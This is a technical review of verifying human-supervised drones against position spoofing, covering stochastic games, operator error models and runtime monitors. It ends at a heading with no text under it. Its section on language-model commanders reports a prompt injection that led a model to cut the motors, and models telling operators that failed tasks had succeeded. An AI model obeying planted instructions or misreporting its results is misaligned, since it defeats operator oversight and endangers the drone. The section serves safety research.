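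Sadigh and colleagues compared three ways of handling the transition probabilities. Exact values gave much lower probabilities of danger, which they considered potentially too optimistic, and intervals gave results that might be "overly-conservative". They preferred a third method, which allows only distributions that fit the observed frequencies well enough as a whole, so the worst case cannot set every probability to its limit at once. They did not compare any of the three with how often the drivers actually left the road, so the results show how much the methods differ but not which is most accurate. Their intervals also had a fixed relative width, regardless of the number of observations. At the "95%" setting, they extended 5 percent either side of the measured value. They note that the method would apply to avionics too.

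He and Parker (2026), in *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, call exact transition probabilities an unrealistic requirement in many real settings. Their method lets several players choose at the same time and assumes the worst values for the probabilities within given intervals. They implemented it in PRISM-games, the extension of PRISM that Feng and colleagues used. With a tool like this, the road-surveillance game could leave the operator's road choices open and replace the invented accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8 with ranges.

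*FormIDEAble* (2026), a framework for systems that must account for people's social behaviour, treats a person's choices as an opponent's moves, but uses estimated weights for the alternatives when the software cannot observe the choice. A drone's software can observe which road the operator picks and react to it, but it can't observe whether the operator's answer in a geolocation task is right.

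### Whether worst-case guarantees are too weak to use

The usual objection to this view is that it plans for operators nobody would employ. Christie and Losey (2025), in *Safe Interactions via Monte Carlo Linear-Quadratic Games*, give the example of a drone flying near a worker. If the worker might do anything at any moment, the drone has to keep moving away and never finishes its job. Operators also normally want the mission to succeed. The review *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) lists treating the human as an adversary as only one option, alongside treating them as a collaborator or as an agent with uncertain behaviour. *Flip-Team* (2026) models the human as a collaborator who shares a cost function with an automatic controller and whose override succeeds with a given probability.

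The complaint is much stronger for some properties than for others. In the road-surveillance game, guaranteeing that the drone never enters a restricted zone requires no assumption about the operator. If the drone flies to w2 first, it can turn back from any road the operator picks there before it reaches a zone. When the operator delegates, the drone can return through w1 and reach w6, where the mission ends, from the safe side. Only the arrival time depends on delegation. By the same hand calculation as before, the expected flying time is $300+120/p_{del}$, or 540 units when the operator delegates half the time.

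Leaving the operator's road choices open works because the drone can undo a bad one. But the drone cannot undo a wrong answer about its position, and in the small mission the check was worthless when the operator could give any answer. For questions about position, the model has to limit the worst case in some way before the operator contributes anything to the guarantee.

Christie and Losey limit it by starting from a prediction $\hat{w}$ of the person's movements and considering only movements $w$ with

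$$\|\hat{w}-w\|^2\leq\lambda.$$

The designer sets $\lambda$. At zero, the drone plans as if the prediction were certain, and as $\lambda$ grows, it plans for a wider range of behaviour, until it allows for almost anything. In simulations with up to ten people who strayed from their predicted straight paths, a larger $\lambda$ led to fewer collisions and longer routes. The method searches for the worst case by random sampling and can miss it in a limited time, so it does not prove a bound. It does let designers choose a level of caution between these extremes.

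Narrowing the assumed range can make a system less safe when a person falls outside it. *Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games* (2024) tested a robot that learned to influence people safely, using predictions of how they would respond. The robot did about as well with a stubborn simulated person, who ignored its influence, as with the people it had trained on, but it collided more often with one who always went for the object that seemed to be the robot's goal. The paper suggests that future systems could switch to a fully worst-case controller when the predictions turn out to be poor. For a supervised drone, that would work for road choices, which the software can compare with its predictions. In a geolocation task, the software has no correct answer to check against, so it could not detect from a single reply that the operator's accuracy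 had dropped below the assumed range.

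## A combined model: an operator with an error rate against a worst-case attacker

Elfar, Pajic and colleagues model the operator and the attacker differently. In their model, a geolocation task succeeds with a known probability, while the attacker can do anything within a stated limit. They do this because an operator who might give any answer would add nothing to a guarantee about the drone's position, and a fixed probability of attack is hard to justify when attackers choose when to strike. *Security-Aware Synthesis Using Delayed-Action Games* (2019) sets out the theory, and *Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols* (2019) adds data from people.

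### The true position and the believed one

The model places the drone on a grid and tracks two positions. The believed position is the one the navigation system reports, and the drone steers by it. The true position is the square the drone is actually over. Both start at a known base. Each time the drone moves in one of eight compass directions, the believed position changes by that move, and the attacker chooses whether the true position changes by the same move or by one in a neighbouring direction. When the drone flies north, for example, the attacker can leave it alone or push it north-east or north-west.

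This limit represents the attacker's need to stay undetected. Elfar and colleagues assume that automatic detectors would catch anything more aggressive, so the guarantee doesn't cover attackers who exceed the limit undetected. Small pushes within the limit still add up, and after six moves north the drone could be six squares to one side, more than half the width of the map in the protocols paper.

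The software can't detect which way the attacker has pushed the drone, but it can keep a list of every square the drone might be over. After $h$ moves north, the list has $2h+1$ squares. In a geolocation task, the operator compares the camera's view of the true square with the map of the believed square, so the probability of success, $p(\text{true},\text{believed})$, depends on both. If the task succeeds, the believed position changes to the true one and the list shrinks to that square. If it fails, neither changes.

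### Letting the attacker move later

In an ordinary stochastic game, every player sees the whole state, including the drone's true position. A synthesis algorithm's best plan would therefore contain rules such as "if the attacker has pushed the drone one square east, steer north-west". The resulting bound would be excellent, but no real drone could follow the plan, because the drone can't observe its true position. Games with hidden information would describe the situation correctly, but the standard model checkers for stochastic games did not support them.

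A delayed-action game solves this by changing the order of play. The drone makes several moves in a row, which the model stores in a list. When the software calls for a geolocation task, the attacker responds to each stored move in order. The drone's plan can't depend on the attacker's choices, because the attacker hasn't made them yet. Nothing in the state needs to be hidden, so PRISM-games can solve the game.

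This example round uses invented numbers. The drone leaves a known square, (0, 0), and flies north. The land one row north is uniform farmland, so an operator who sees the wrong field recognises the mismatch only half the time. The squares two rows north are easier to tell apart. A hazard zone lies three rows north and three squares east.

| Moves before the check | Squares the drone may be over | Lowest chance that the check succeeds | Could the attacker reach the hazard? |
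|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.5 | no |
| 2 | 5 | 0.8 | no |
| 3 | 7 | 0.9 | yes |

The best plan is to check after two moves, and the round then goes as follows:

1. The drone flies north twice. Its believed position becomes (0, 2), and the list holds "north, north".
2. The software calls for the check, and the attacker now plays its two moves. Suppose it leaves the first alone and turns the second into north-east. The true position is (1, 2).
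3. With probability 0.8 the check succeeds. The believed position changes to (1, 2), the model clears the list, and a new round starts from there.
4. With probability 0.2 the check fails. The believed position stays at (0, 2), and the model keeps the drone's moves but discards the attacker's. The drone can fly on or ask again.

Elfar and colleagues prove that, despite this reordering, every run of the hidden-information game that starts and ends with the drone's position known has a matching run in the delayed-action game, with the same moves by each player and the same probability. The proof goes check by check, since the two games can differ only between checks.

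The delayed game also contains extra runs, because after a failed check the attacker restarts from the last known position and can replace its earlier moves with different ones. It also knows the drone's whole route up to the check. A real attacker has neither advantage, so the computed guarantee is cautious. Elfar and colleagues acknowledge that strategies computed this way are inherently conservative and that for some systems no plan will meet the requirements.

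### What the two case studies found

In both papers, a round must satisfy

$$\neg\textit{hazard}\ U^{\leq k}\ (\textit{locate}\wedge\textit{reach}),$$

which means that within $k$ steps the drone gets to an acceptable checkpoint and a geolocation task succeeds there, with no hazard on the way. The algorithm looks for the flight path and the moment for the check that make this most likely against the worst attacker. It then does the same for every square where the next round could start. Once it has a plan for each, it treats whole rounds as single steps. The attacker has the only choices left, so the result is a Markov decision process, which gives the probability of reaching the final target with a given number of checks.

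The games paper uses an eight-by-eight map. If the attacker can start pushing after the second step of the first round, the check is most likely to succeed after the fourth step, and the drone is still guaranteed to avoid hazards for up to six steps. If the attacker can start one step earlier, the check is most likely to succeed after the third step, and by the sixth step no safe path exists. For the whole mission, Elfar and colleagues found that the drone needs at least three geolocation tasks to have any guaranteed chance of reaching the target. With three, the probability is between 33.7 and 94.4 percent.

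Only the lower figure is a guarantee. The upper figure is the probability if the attacker behaves in the way that suits the drone best. Both figures use the same operator model, so the whole 60-point gap comes from the attacker's behaviour. A drone that does not reach the target within three checks may have run out of checks without coming to harm.

On the protocols paper's ten-by-ten map, the drone needs more than four tasks for a non-zero guarantee. The longer the drone waits, the closer it usually gets to the target, but the chance of a correct answer tends to fall. In the first round, a check after six steps was a good compromise, with a smaller detour than checks at neighbouring steps and almost the same chance of a correct answer as a check after seven or eight. The two papers use different maps and probabilities, so the difference between "three" and "more than four" isn't evidence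 of a disagreement about operators.

Both models also stop the attacker from acting at the start of a round. Without that pause, the attacker could keep the drone circling near the target forever. Elfar and colleagues call the pause a practical assumption, but a real attacker has no obvious reason to pause because an operator has answered correctly.

The planning horizon, the number of steps a round can last, makes the computation demanding. Each step combines eight drone moves with three attacker moves, so the number of states could in principle grow by a factor of 24 per step. Elfar and colleagues report much slower growth for the first round in the protocols paper, because the game stops branching when it reaches a hazard zone.

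| Horizon | States | Time to build the model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 948 | 3 seconds |
| 4 | 5,976 | 13 seconds |
| 5 | 28,345 | 67 seconds |
| 6 | 119,078 | 6 minutes |
| 7 | 490,021 | 26 minutes |
| 8 | 2,165,888 | 92 minutes |

Splitting the mission into rounds keeps the analysis manageable. Each round starts from a known position, so a computer can analyse the rounds separately and in parallel, and the model that joins them has only 12,704 states. The split works because only the position carries over from one round to the next. An operator's fatigue would carry over too, so with a fatigue counter like the one in the road-surveillance model, the algorithm would have to analyse each starting square once for every value of the counter.

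### Where the success probability comes from

In the games paper, Elfar and colleagues assigned a probability to each pair of squares based on features such as landmarks, then smoothed the probabilities with a Gaussian filter, which replaces each one with a weighted average of its neighbours. Smoothing is a reasonable way to remove accidental jumps, but it also raises the probability for an isolated pair of lookalike squares, which a worst-case attacker would aim for. The paper refers readers to the protocols paper for probabilities "extracted from experiments with human operators".

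The protocols paper does describe an experiment in which 36 people performed geolocation tasks, but Elfar and colleagues used it to learn which features people look at, and did not fit $p$ to those people's right and wrong answers. For $p$ they ran a survey. Each participant saw 100 pairs of locations and rated them from 1 (very similar) to 5 (very dissimilar). The researchers labelled the locations by terrain, road layout and landmarks, and also computed how closely the road patterns of each pair matched. They then trained an ensemble of decision trees to predict the ratings. If $s$ is the predicted similarity on a scale from 0 to 1, the model sets

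$$p=\begin{cases}s & \text{if the two locations are the same}\\ 1-s & \text{if they are different.}\end{cases}$$

The predictor's root-mean-square error was 0.635, presumably in points on the five-point scale, since on a scale from 0 to 1 a constant guess of 0.5 would do better. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the error is about 0.16, so $p$ is typically off by that much even as a forecast of ratings. If a mission needs five successful checks, a drop in $p$ from 0.8 to 0.64 cuts its chance of success from 33 to 11 percent.

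A more basic problem is that the ratings measure how alike two places look, not how often people confuse them. If everyone rates two different places 4, for fairly dissimilar, the formula gives a $p$ of about 0.75, even though everyone might correctly answer "mismatch" if asked. It gives about 0.25 for a lookalike pair that everyone rates 2, even though the pair might fool all of them. The ratings probably put pairs in roughly the right order of difficulty, which is enough to steer a flight path towards distinctive ground. Using them as probabilities in a guarantee would require measuring how often people confuse pairs with a given rating, which the survey didn't do.

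Elfar and colleagues tested whether the planned routes help people. They computed a shortest path and a safest path to the same target. For each path, they collected pictures of the places where an attacker could divert the drone. Participants saw the target alongside one picture from each set and chose the picture they were less likely to confuse with the target. People who had enough time tended to choose the picture from the safest path, as the planner predicted. Another group, with a tight time limit, showed no significant preference. They said afterwards that they had mostly picked the upper picture because they had no time to look at the lower one.

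Time pressure therefore matters, but $p$ does not account for it, or for skill, workload or repetition. *Modeling and Design of Assured and Adaptive Cyber-Physical Systems* (Elfar, 2022) also applies stochastic games to chips that move droplets across a grid of electrodes. The planner for these chips uses sensor readings of each electrode's health to reroute droplets as electrodes wear out. The geolocation model has no comparable measurement of the operator's performance.

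The last assumption is that the camera can be trusted. According to Duke University's project page, the team's simulator stages an attack by feeding false coordinates to the map while the video continues to show the drone's true surroundings. An attacker who could also replace the video with footage of the reported position would make the operator's comparison of the two useless, whatever the value of $p$.

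### What a wrong answer costs in the model

The model has one outcome for a correct answer and one for an incorrect answer. An actual check can go four ways.

| Position report | Operator's answer | In a real mission | In the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | match | the drone flies on, its position confirmed | success |
| true | mismatch | a needless recall or diversion | failure: the drone flies on or asks again |
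| false | mismatch | the software learns that the position is wrong | success: the software learns the true position |
| false | match | the drone flies on, with a false position confirmed | failure: the drone flies on or asks again |

The last row is the most serious. In the model, the software registers a wrong "match" as a failed check, keeps its list of possible squares and can request another check. In a real mission nothing reveals that the match is wrong, so the software would cut its list to a single, wrong square, and any later pushes would add to an error it had already ruled out.

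The protocols paper defines $p$ as the probability of a correct answer, which doesn't fit a more generous reading of "failure" as an operator answering "can't tell". Under that reading, a failure would be visible and asking again would make sense, but $p$ would have to be the probability of a conclusive answer, with wrong answers as a third outcome.

Repairing this would require a much larger model. After a wrong "match", the software would start the next round with the wrong position for the drone, so the rounds would no longer be separate problems. The model's states would have to include the drone's moves since the last correct answer. If one wrong answer turned two four-step rounds into one eight-step round, the number of states would rise from about 6,000 to over two million, judging by the protocols paper's figures.

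The third row is also too favourable to the mission. Elfar and colleagues note that they consider only whether two locations are the same, not how to find the drone's actual coordinates. Yet in the model, a successful check gives the software those coordinates. An operator who correctly answers "mismatch" has shown only that the reported position is wrong. The mission would still need another way to locate the drone, or would have to be abandoned.

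False alarms have almost no effect in the model, because each one counts as a failed attempt and the drone carries on. If a "mismatch" sent the drone home instead, an operator with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 would let it through three checks only 73 percent of the time, even with no attacker. The upper figure of 94.4 percent doesn't account for these recalls.

Trukhina and Vashkelis (2026), in *SASGeo*, propose a rule that does price both mistakes, although for software that estimates a position from the camera. Let $C_{FF}$ be the cost of accepting a false position and $C_{MR}$ the cost of rejecting a true one. The software should accept a position only if

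$$P(\text{false}\mid\text{evidence})<\frac{C_{MR}}{C_{FF}+C_{MR}}.$$

The same rule works for an operator's answer. In the small mission, where one report in ten is false, the probability that a report is false after the operator answers "match" is $0.02/(0.02+0.81)$, or 2.4 percent. Flying on is worthwhile as long as losing the drone is less than about 40 times as bad as a wasted flight. If it is worse than that, the drone should go home even after a "match". The calculation needs a probability of attack, and a model with a worst-case attacker has none. A game could instead bound harm and wasted flights separately, and the designer would weigh the two. Trukhina and Vashkelis have tried their method only on synthetic maps, with an uncalibrated score in place of the probability.

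### Software that does the same comparison

Elfar and colleagues wrote in 2019 that people were likely to outperform automation in such uncertain situations. Since then, software that locates a drone by matching its camera picture to a map has improved a great deal. In *Exploring the best way for UAV visual localization*, Ye, Teng and colleagues (2025) tested many such methods on pictures from low-flying drones in 15 Chinese cities, taken at camera angles from straight down to nearly level. The full set has 18,000 pictures. The table shows how often the best combination of methods came within a given distance of the true position.

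| Reference map | Within 5 m | Within 10 m | Within 20 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| detailed aerial survey | 74.1% | 87.7% | 94.2% |
| satellite images | 18.5% | 38.7% | 58.5% |

These figures are for finding a position, which is harder than checking one. To compare them with an operator's, suppose the software reports a mismatch whenever its estimate is more than 20 metres from the satellite-navigation position. With the aerial map, it raises a false alarm only when its estimate is off by more than 20 metres, which happens 5.8 percent of the time. If an attacker has shifted the reported position by more than 40 metres, the software can miss the attack only if its error is also that large, so it misses at most about 5.8 percent of such attacks. The true miss rate is probably far lower, since a bad estimate would also have to land close to the false position. The people in the 36-person experiment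 were wrong in roughly one attempt in six, though they used a simulated map. With satellite images, the same rule gives a false alarm 41.5 percent of the time, so the software would be a poor substitute for a person.

Ye and colleagues point out that someone has to survey the area beforehand to make a detailed aerial map, which rules out using one for an urgent rescue or a long flight. Accuracy also falls when the camera looks sideways instead of down, or when the drone's heading sensor is badly wrong.

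Terlizzi and Fathian (2026), in *Large-Scale Geometric Map-Based Localization of UAVs in GNSS-Denied Urban Environments*, match the pattern of buildings below the drone to a public database of building outlines, without using satellite pictures. They tested the method on seven real flights and gave the software no satellite-navigation position. It found the drone on all seven flights when the search area was 254 square kilometres, and on five when it was 452, with final errors of about 4 to 41 metres. The method gathers data over a flight of up to a few kilometres, so it can't answer from a single look as an operator does. It also works only where there are buildings.

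Other recent results support the same conclusion. *Beyond Matching to Tiles* (2026) reports an average error of 8.6 metres, compared with about 30 metres for earlier methods that match a picture to a map tile. In *DiffusionUavLoc* (2025), the leading methods rank the right satellite tile first about 94 to 95 percent of the time on a standard benchmark. Such scores count candidate tiles before any step that verifies them, as *Altitude-Adaptive UAV-to-Map Image Matching for Aerial Geo-Localization* (2026) explains of its own results, so they are not hit rates for attacks.

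Software can also check far more often. *PiLoT v2* (2026) describes a system that locates a drone 17 times a second, tested on real flights over ground that had changed since it was mapped. In the delayed-action game, a reliable check after every move would allow the attacker only one push. But failures cluster, so frequent checks help less than they would if failures were independent. *Beyond Paired Data* (2025) found that most of its method's failures came in continuous stretches, often when the drone had dropped sharply.

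*A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) still lists stealthy spoofing as hard to detect and notes that camera-based defences need visible features. Trukhina and Vashkelis write that map matching may not work well over forests, deserts, snowfields and open water. Human operators probably can't do much better there, since those in the protocols paper relied on roads, changes in terrain and landmarks.

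A benchmark average also gives no protection against an attacker who chooses where to push the drone. A guarantee requires a separate $p(\text{true},\text{believed})$ for the software for every pair of squares, just as it does for the operator. The software's clearest advantage is that it can be tested on every pair. A ten-by-ten map has 10,000 pairs, while each person in the similarity survey rated 100 pairs. The most accurate matcher that Ye and colleagues tested took about two-thirds of a second per picture. At that speed, a computer could try every pair once in about two hours, then repeat the test in different light or with an older map.

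Over built-up land with a detailed, recent map, a person is probably no longer more accurate than software, although none of these studies compared the two on the same pictures. When only satellite images are available, an operator may still be more accurate. An operator could also take the cases where the software rejects its own match as too ambiguous. These would be harder than average, so a $p$ measured on ordinary pictures would overstate the operator's accuracy on them.

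## The view that a guarantee should not rest on the operator

The combined model needs a probability of success for every geolocation task. Some researchers think a guarantee shouldn't depend on such a number. Safety scientists argue that an operator's failure rate is not a stable property of the operator. Engineers have a more practical reason for leaving it out, since they can prove many useful things about a mission without it.

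### Why a failure rate may describe the situation

Human reliability analysis, which supplies the probabilities in Bolton and colleagues' model, began in the 1960s. Simon French writes that its early methods treated people like any other component that could fail, and that analysts traced the consequences of a failure through a fault tree. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, argue that this analogy with machines misrepresents how people work. Some of the premises behind the case against the analogy apply to a drone operator better than others.

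People often call an action an error only because it ended badly, and might have called the same action good judgement if it had ended well. Hollnagel and Dekker note that a broken procedure is a common explanation for an accident, although breaking it can be safer in an unusual situation. This premise applies to decisions such as which road a drone should follow, but only weakly to a geolocation task. The reported position is true or false before the operator answers, so a researcher who knows the truth can mark the answer without waiting for the outcome.

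People also adapt to their equipment. Hollnagel and Dekker distinguish work as designers and managers imagine it from work as people do it. They describe a hospital where anaesthetic teams had to reconfigure a new monitoring display before every heart operation because they couldn't otherwise follow rapid changes in blood pressure. The teams came to call the result the "normal" screen. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, mentions an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. A model based on the official procedures would be wrong about both workplaces.

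Any model that describes the operator and the drone separately and then joins them has a problem when changes to the drone affect the operator's behaviour. For example, if a new alarm on the drone changes how carefully the operator looks at the camera picture, the operator's hit rate measured with the old alarm no longer applies.

Designers can make operators behave more like the model by restricting what operators can say, but this loses information. Hollnagel and Dekker argue that because a program recognises only certain inputs, its designers end up treating the user as a machine with a fixed set of responses. An operator with two buttons, "match" and "mismatch", cannot report that the video has frozen or that the map is ten years old.

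This view also rests on the premise that people rescue situations that no designer foresaw. Bainbridge points out that designers who try to eliminate the operator still leave the operator the tasks they don't know how to automate. Written procedures can't cover everything, so the operator has to fill the gaps. A model checker can't account for such rescues, because the model's states include neither the unforeseen situation nor the operator's way out of it. An error rate therefore counts operators' mistakes in foreseen situations without counting these rescues.

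Finally, an operator's performance depends heavily on conditions. Bainbridge cites studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Skills also fade without use, and someone who takes over suddenly has to act before they fully understand the situation. *Human Reliability Assessment in Context* concludes that analysts should look for variability in the context instead of a human error probability. *State of science evolving perspectives on human error* similarly recommends moving from individual errors to failures of whole systems. The engineer Nancy Leveson has long argued that components can all work as specified and still cause an accident together.

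### The modeller's reply

If conditions cause an operator's errors, a modeller can include those conditions in the model. Suppose an operator catches 90 percent of attacks during the first half hour of a watch and 60 percent after that. The average is 84 percent if four-fifths of the attacks come in the first half hour, but 66 percent if only one-fifth do. The critics are right that the average describes the operator poorly, but a model that includes time on watch can use the two rates directly. Feng and colleagues did something similar with workload and fatigue.

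This works only for conditions that somebody has thought of and measured. Six conditions with three levels each have 729 combinations. Testing each combination 40 times would take 29,160 cases and still give only a rough hit rate for each. Researchers could use fewer cases by assuming a simple rule for how the conditions combine, but they would then have to test that rule.

The modeller can also reply that refusing to state a number still leaves one implied. In the small mission, the hazard probability is $q(1-h)$, where $q=0.1$ is the probability of a false report and $h$ is the hit rate. Anyone who approves the mission on the grounds that this probability is at most $b$ has accepted that

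$$h\geq 1-\frac{b}{q}.$$

For a limit of 0.05, the operator must catch at least half of the attacks, whether or not anyone writes that down.

The critique is therefore a stronger objection to using a single average rate than to using probabilities at all. A critic who wants no operator number in the safety argument has to set $h$ to zero, giving the operator no credit, and find the missing protection elsewhere.

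### Limits that hold whatever anyone commands

Runtime assurance provides some of that protection. A complex controller flies the drone, and a simple monitor checks each command before it takes effect. If a command could take the drone past a limit, a recovery controller takes over and, for example, brakes or turns back. The proof covers the monitor, the recovery controller and the drone's motion. It requires no assumptions about the complex controller, which can be a planning program, a neural network or a person.

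A geofence, a boundary that the drone must not cross, shows how such a proof works. Suppose the drone flies straight at the fence at speed $v$, the monitor takes time $t$ to react, the drone then brakes at rate $a$, and its reported position is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$. The monitor has to step in while the reported distance to the fence is still at least

$$vt+\frac{v^2}{2a}+\varepsilon.$$

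A drone flying at 15 metres per second needs 33 metres to stop before the fence, given a half-second delay, braking at 5 metres per second squared and a position error of up to 3 metres. If it always starts to brake by that distance, it never crosses the fence, whatever the operator has told it to do.

Failsafes are automatic responses to particular faults, such as landing when the battery runs low or the radio link drops. Bainbridge argued that failures that develop within seconds and without warning need a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the system. For slower failures, a well-practised operator may be able to gain time to respond.

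Engineers can combine proofs about separate parts of a drone with assume-guarantee contracts. Each contract states what a component guarantees as long as its assumptions about its surroundings hold. Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025), in *ScenicProver*, used such contracts for a simulated drone that flies along a wall in wind, with no operator in the model. The drone gets its position both from satellite navigation and from a camera combined with motion sensors. Vin and colleagues proved contracts for the controllers and for the filter that combines the two sources. They assumed that satellite navigation is accurate when reception is good, and that the camera and motion sensors are accurate in light wind.

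All the rated conditions hold in 53 percent of the simulated scenes, so the proofs cover those scenes and no testing is needed there. Vin and colleagues used all their testing time on the other 47 percent. After eight hours of simulation, they could guarantee correct behaviour with probability at least 99.81 percent, compared with 99.61 percent when they tested the drone as a whole for the same time, both with 99.9 percent confidence. The guarantee therefore allows about half as much risk of incorrect behaviour, but it depends on the assumed accuracy of the sensors.

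### Contracts about how the team reacts to an answer

A contract can include an operator without specifying how often the operator is right. *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues, 2021) studies a small passenger aircraft flying between tall buildings that can disrupt satellite navigation. A software copilot compares positions from GPS, a laser scanner and a motion sensor. It alerts the pilot when one of these looks unreliable, and the pilot agrees or disagrees.

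The pilot's contract says that they answer every such alert, one time step after it appears. From this and the software's contract, Bhattacharyya and colleagues proved properties such as these:

- If the pilot disagrees that the sensor in use is unreliable, the aircraft keeps using it.
- If the pilot agrees and the copilot has recommended another sensor, the aircraft switches to that one.
- If the aircraft is using an unreliable sensor, then the pilot disagreed with the alert, the sensor has only just become unreliable, or no reliable sensor was available one step earlier.

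All three properties hold even if the pilot is always wrong. A pilot who rejects a correct alert leaves the aircraft relying on a bad sensor, and the last property explicitly allows this. The proof therefore narrows down how the aircraft could end up using a bad sensor, but doesn't limit how often it happens.

The guarantee still assumes that the pilot will answer, and on time. Bhattacharyya and colleagues left late and missing answers to future work. They acknowledge that nobody can impose a requirement on a person as they would on a component, but an interface can enforce some expectations, for instance by greying out the "abort landing" button except during landing. A designer could handle silence similarly, by having the software treat it as "disagree" after a set time.

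The exercise also revealed mistakes in the design. The copilot program did not respond when the pilot agreed or disagreed, because another part of the software was handling the pilot's response. The program could also recommend switching to a sensor without checking that the sensor was reliable. Better pilot judgement would not have fixed the first mistake, and a pilot who trusted the recommendation could have made the second one worse.

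### Drones directed by language models

A language model that gives a drone its orders raises much the same problem as a human operator, because nobody can prove its decisions will be right. In *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control*, Ramos Silva and Burke (2026) treat the model as an "untrusted commander". Their server offers the model 98 functions, such as taking off or flying to a point, and checks every call against fixed rules before anything reaches the drone. The rules cover height, speed, a geofence and how dangerous the command is. The checks add about 0.12 milliseconds to a typical call, while the models typically take 0.6 to 3.1 seconds per turn.

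In 110 simulated trials, Ramos Silva and Burke told models to fly to a point 50 kilometres away, outside the geofence. The models declined in 48 trials, and the server blocked every attempt in the other 62. With an older server that has no geofence, the drone left the permitted zone in 9 of 30 trials. If the 62 trials were a random sample, the absence of failures would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 4.7 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Because the checks are deterministic, a proof that covers every possible command would be better evidence than more trials. Ramos Silva and Burke list that proof as future work. In their own testing, they also found defects in the safety checks, including one that could have hidden a breach of the fence.

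A safeguard that relied on the model did much worse. Before a dangerous command such as cutting the motors, the server sends the model a warning with a one-time code, and the model confirms by sending the code back. Ramos Silva and Burke planted an instruction to cut the motors in the text the model was reading. With its reasoning switched off, Grok 4.20 returned the code and cut the motors in all ten trials, though the drone was on the ground each time. With its reasoning on, it refused every time. They propose adding a button that only a person can press, but have not built it. With this button, they could prove that the model can never cut the motors without a person's confirmation, but not that the person would press the button only when they should.

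The operator would also need information that is independent of the model. Of 1,037 scored trials, 124 failed, and in half of those the model reported success to the operator. An operator who relied on the model's report would have missed those failures, which the flight records showed.

*An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* describes a swarm system that relies on an operator to confirm every plan. Ten operators each tried four methods in ten simulated disaster scenes, giving 400 trials. Compared with a conventional command interface, the system cut completion time by about 64 percent, improved the success rate by 7 percent and lowered the operators' workload ratings by 43 percent. The paper argues that confirmation completely removes the risk of model errors during execution. Confirmation ensures that the drones run the code the operator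 approved, but an operator can approve a faulty plan. The gains in speed and success come from the whole system and don't measure how many bad plans the operators caught.

Other checks examine messages on their way to the drone. In *From High-Level Types to Low-Level Monitors*, Amorim, Gazzillo and colleagues (2026) generate monitors from a formal description of the order and content of messages that the ground station and drone may exchange. In their example, a flight plan upload, the ground station announces how many waypoints it will send and must then send exactly that many, in order. Flight software once accepted fewer than announced, so a drone could fly a mixture of old and new waypoints. The monitor blocks such a sequence and takes about 4 microseconds per message. They argue informally that the monitor's code follows the formal description, but leave the proof for later.

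The monitor is meant to stop harmful messages even from a disgruntled employee at the ground station, so it doesn't rely on the operator being trustworthy. But in the flight-plan example it checks only the number and order of the waypoints, not their locations, so it would let through a complete, correctly ordered plan that leads into a hazard zone.

Checking whether a decision makes sense is harder. *Cognition Envelopes for Bounded Decision Making in Autonomous UAS Operations* (Alarcón Granadeno, Russell Bernal and colleagues, 2026) describes such a check for drones searching for a missing person. When a drone finds a possible clue, such as a glove, a language model proposes where to search next. A separate program estimates how likely the missing person is to be in each area, based on walking speeds, terrain and the time since the last sighting. It accepts a proposal that scores well on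 two measures, sends one with a borderline score to a human, and rejects the rest. The table shows the results when the program did not take the new clue into account.

| Position of the clue | Accepted | Sent to a person | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| within the expected search area | 53% | 43% | 5% |
| far from the last sighting | 26% | 30% | 44% |

The check leaves a large share of the decisions, the borderline ones, to the operator. When the program updates its estimates to include the clue, it accepts more proposals but becomes less independent of the language model, which classifies clues as relevant or irrelevant. A clue classified as relevant raises the estimated probability that the missing person is nearby. If the model wrongly attributes a stranger's glove to the missing person, it may propose a search near the glove, and the check becomes more likely to accept that proposal.

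### When all the sensors agree on a false position

None of these checks rules out a falsified position. Ramos Silva and Burke state that their results assume correct telemetry, the data that the drone reports about itself. In the passenger aircraft study, a sensor counts as reliable if the position it reports is close to the one reported by at least one other sensor, so two sensors with the same error would both pass. The wall-following study relies on the assumption that satellite navigation is accurate when reception is good. A strong counterfeit signal can look like good reception, so an attack could fall among the 53 percent of scenes that Vin and colleagues did not need to simulate.

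When every sensor agrees on a false position, no check that uses only their readings can help. Suppose the readings are exactly what they would be if the position were true. A check that raises the alarm with probability $a$ on those readings does so whether or not there is an attack, so its hit rate and its false-alarm rate are both $a$. In the small mission, the probability that a report is false after such a check has passed it is

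$$\frac{0.1(1-a)}{0.1(1-a)+0.9(1-a)}=0.1,$$

the same as before the check. A person who sees only the same readings can't do any better.

Disagreement between sensors can reveal an attack, but only if the software checks for it. The filter in the wall-following study takes the median of the two sensors' distances to the wall and its own previous result. Suppose the drone is 10 metres from the wall and approaching, the camera-based distance is correct, and a false satellite position puts the wall 15 metres away. When the drone is one metre closer, the filter takes the median of 15, 9 and 10, which is 10. After another metre, it takes the median of 15, 8 and 10, which is still 10. Unless the filter adjusts its previous result for the drone's movement, the combined distance stays at 10 metres until the drone hits the wall. The contract is still correct, because it assumes that both sensors are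 accurate, but an alarm triggered by the growing gap between them would catch the attack.

A patient attacker can keep that gap small. Many motion sensors measure the drone's movement rather than its position, so software often compares movements. If it tolerates a difference of 0.1 metres per second, an attacker can shift the reported position by 60 metres in ten minutes, while the geofence calculation above allowed for 3 metres. The monitor would keep the reported position inside the fence while the drone was outside, and a failsafe that flies the drone home would use the same false position.

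Detecting this requires information that the attacker has not falsified. It could come from a ground radar, the direction from which the satellite signal arrives, or a camera picture compared with a map by a person or software. An operator is useful here because they can bring in such information, not because a person is better at interpreting the same readings.

Engineers can prove that a drone will avoid hazards without relying on an operator if they limit how long it flies on an unconfirmed position. Suppose the drone starts from a known position, its planned route stays at least 300 metres from any hazard, and an undetected attacker can push it off course by at most 0.5 metres per second. The drone can't reach a hazard for at least ten minutes. If a timer makes it land where it is before then, without using its reported position, the proof holds whatever the operator does. Elfar and colleagues'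 six-step limit on safe flight before a check has the same basis.

### What remains for the operator

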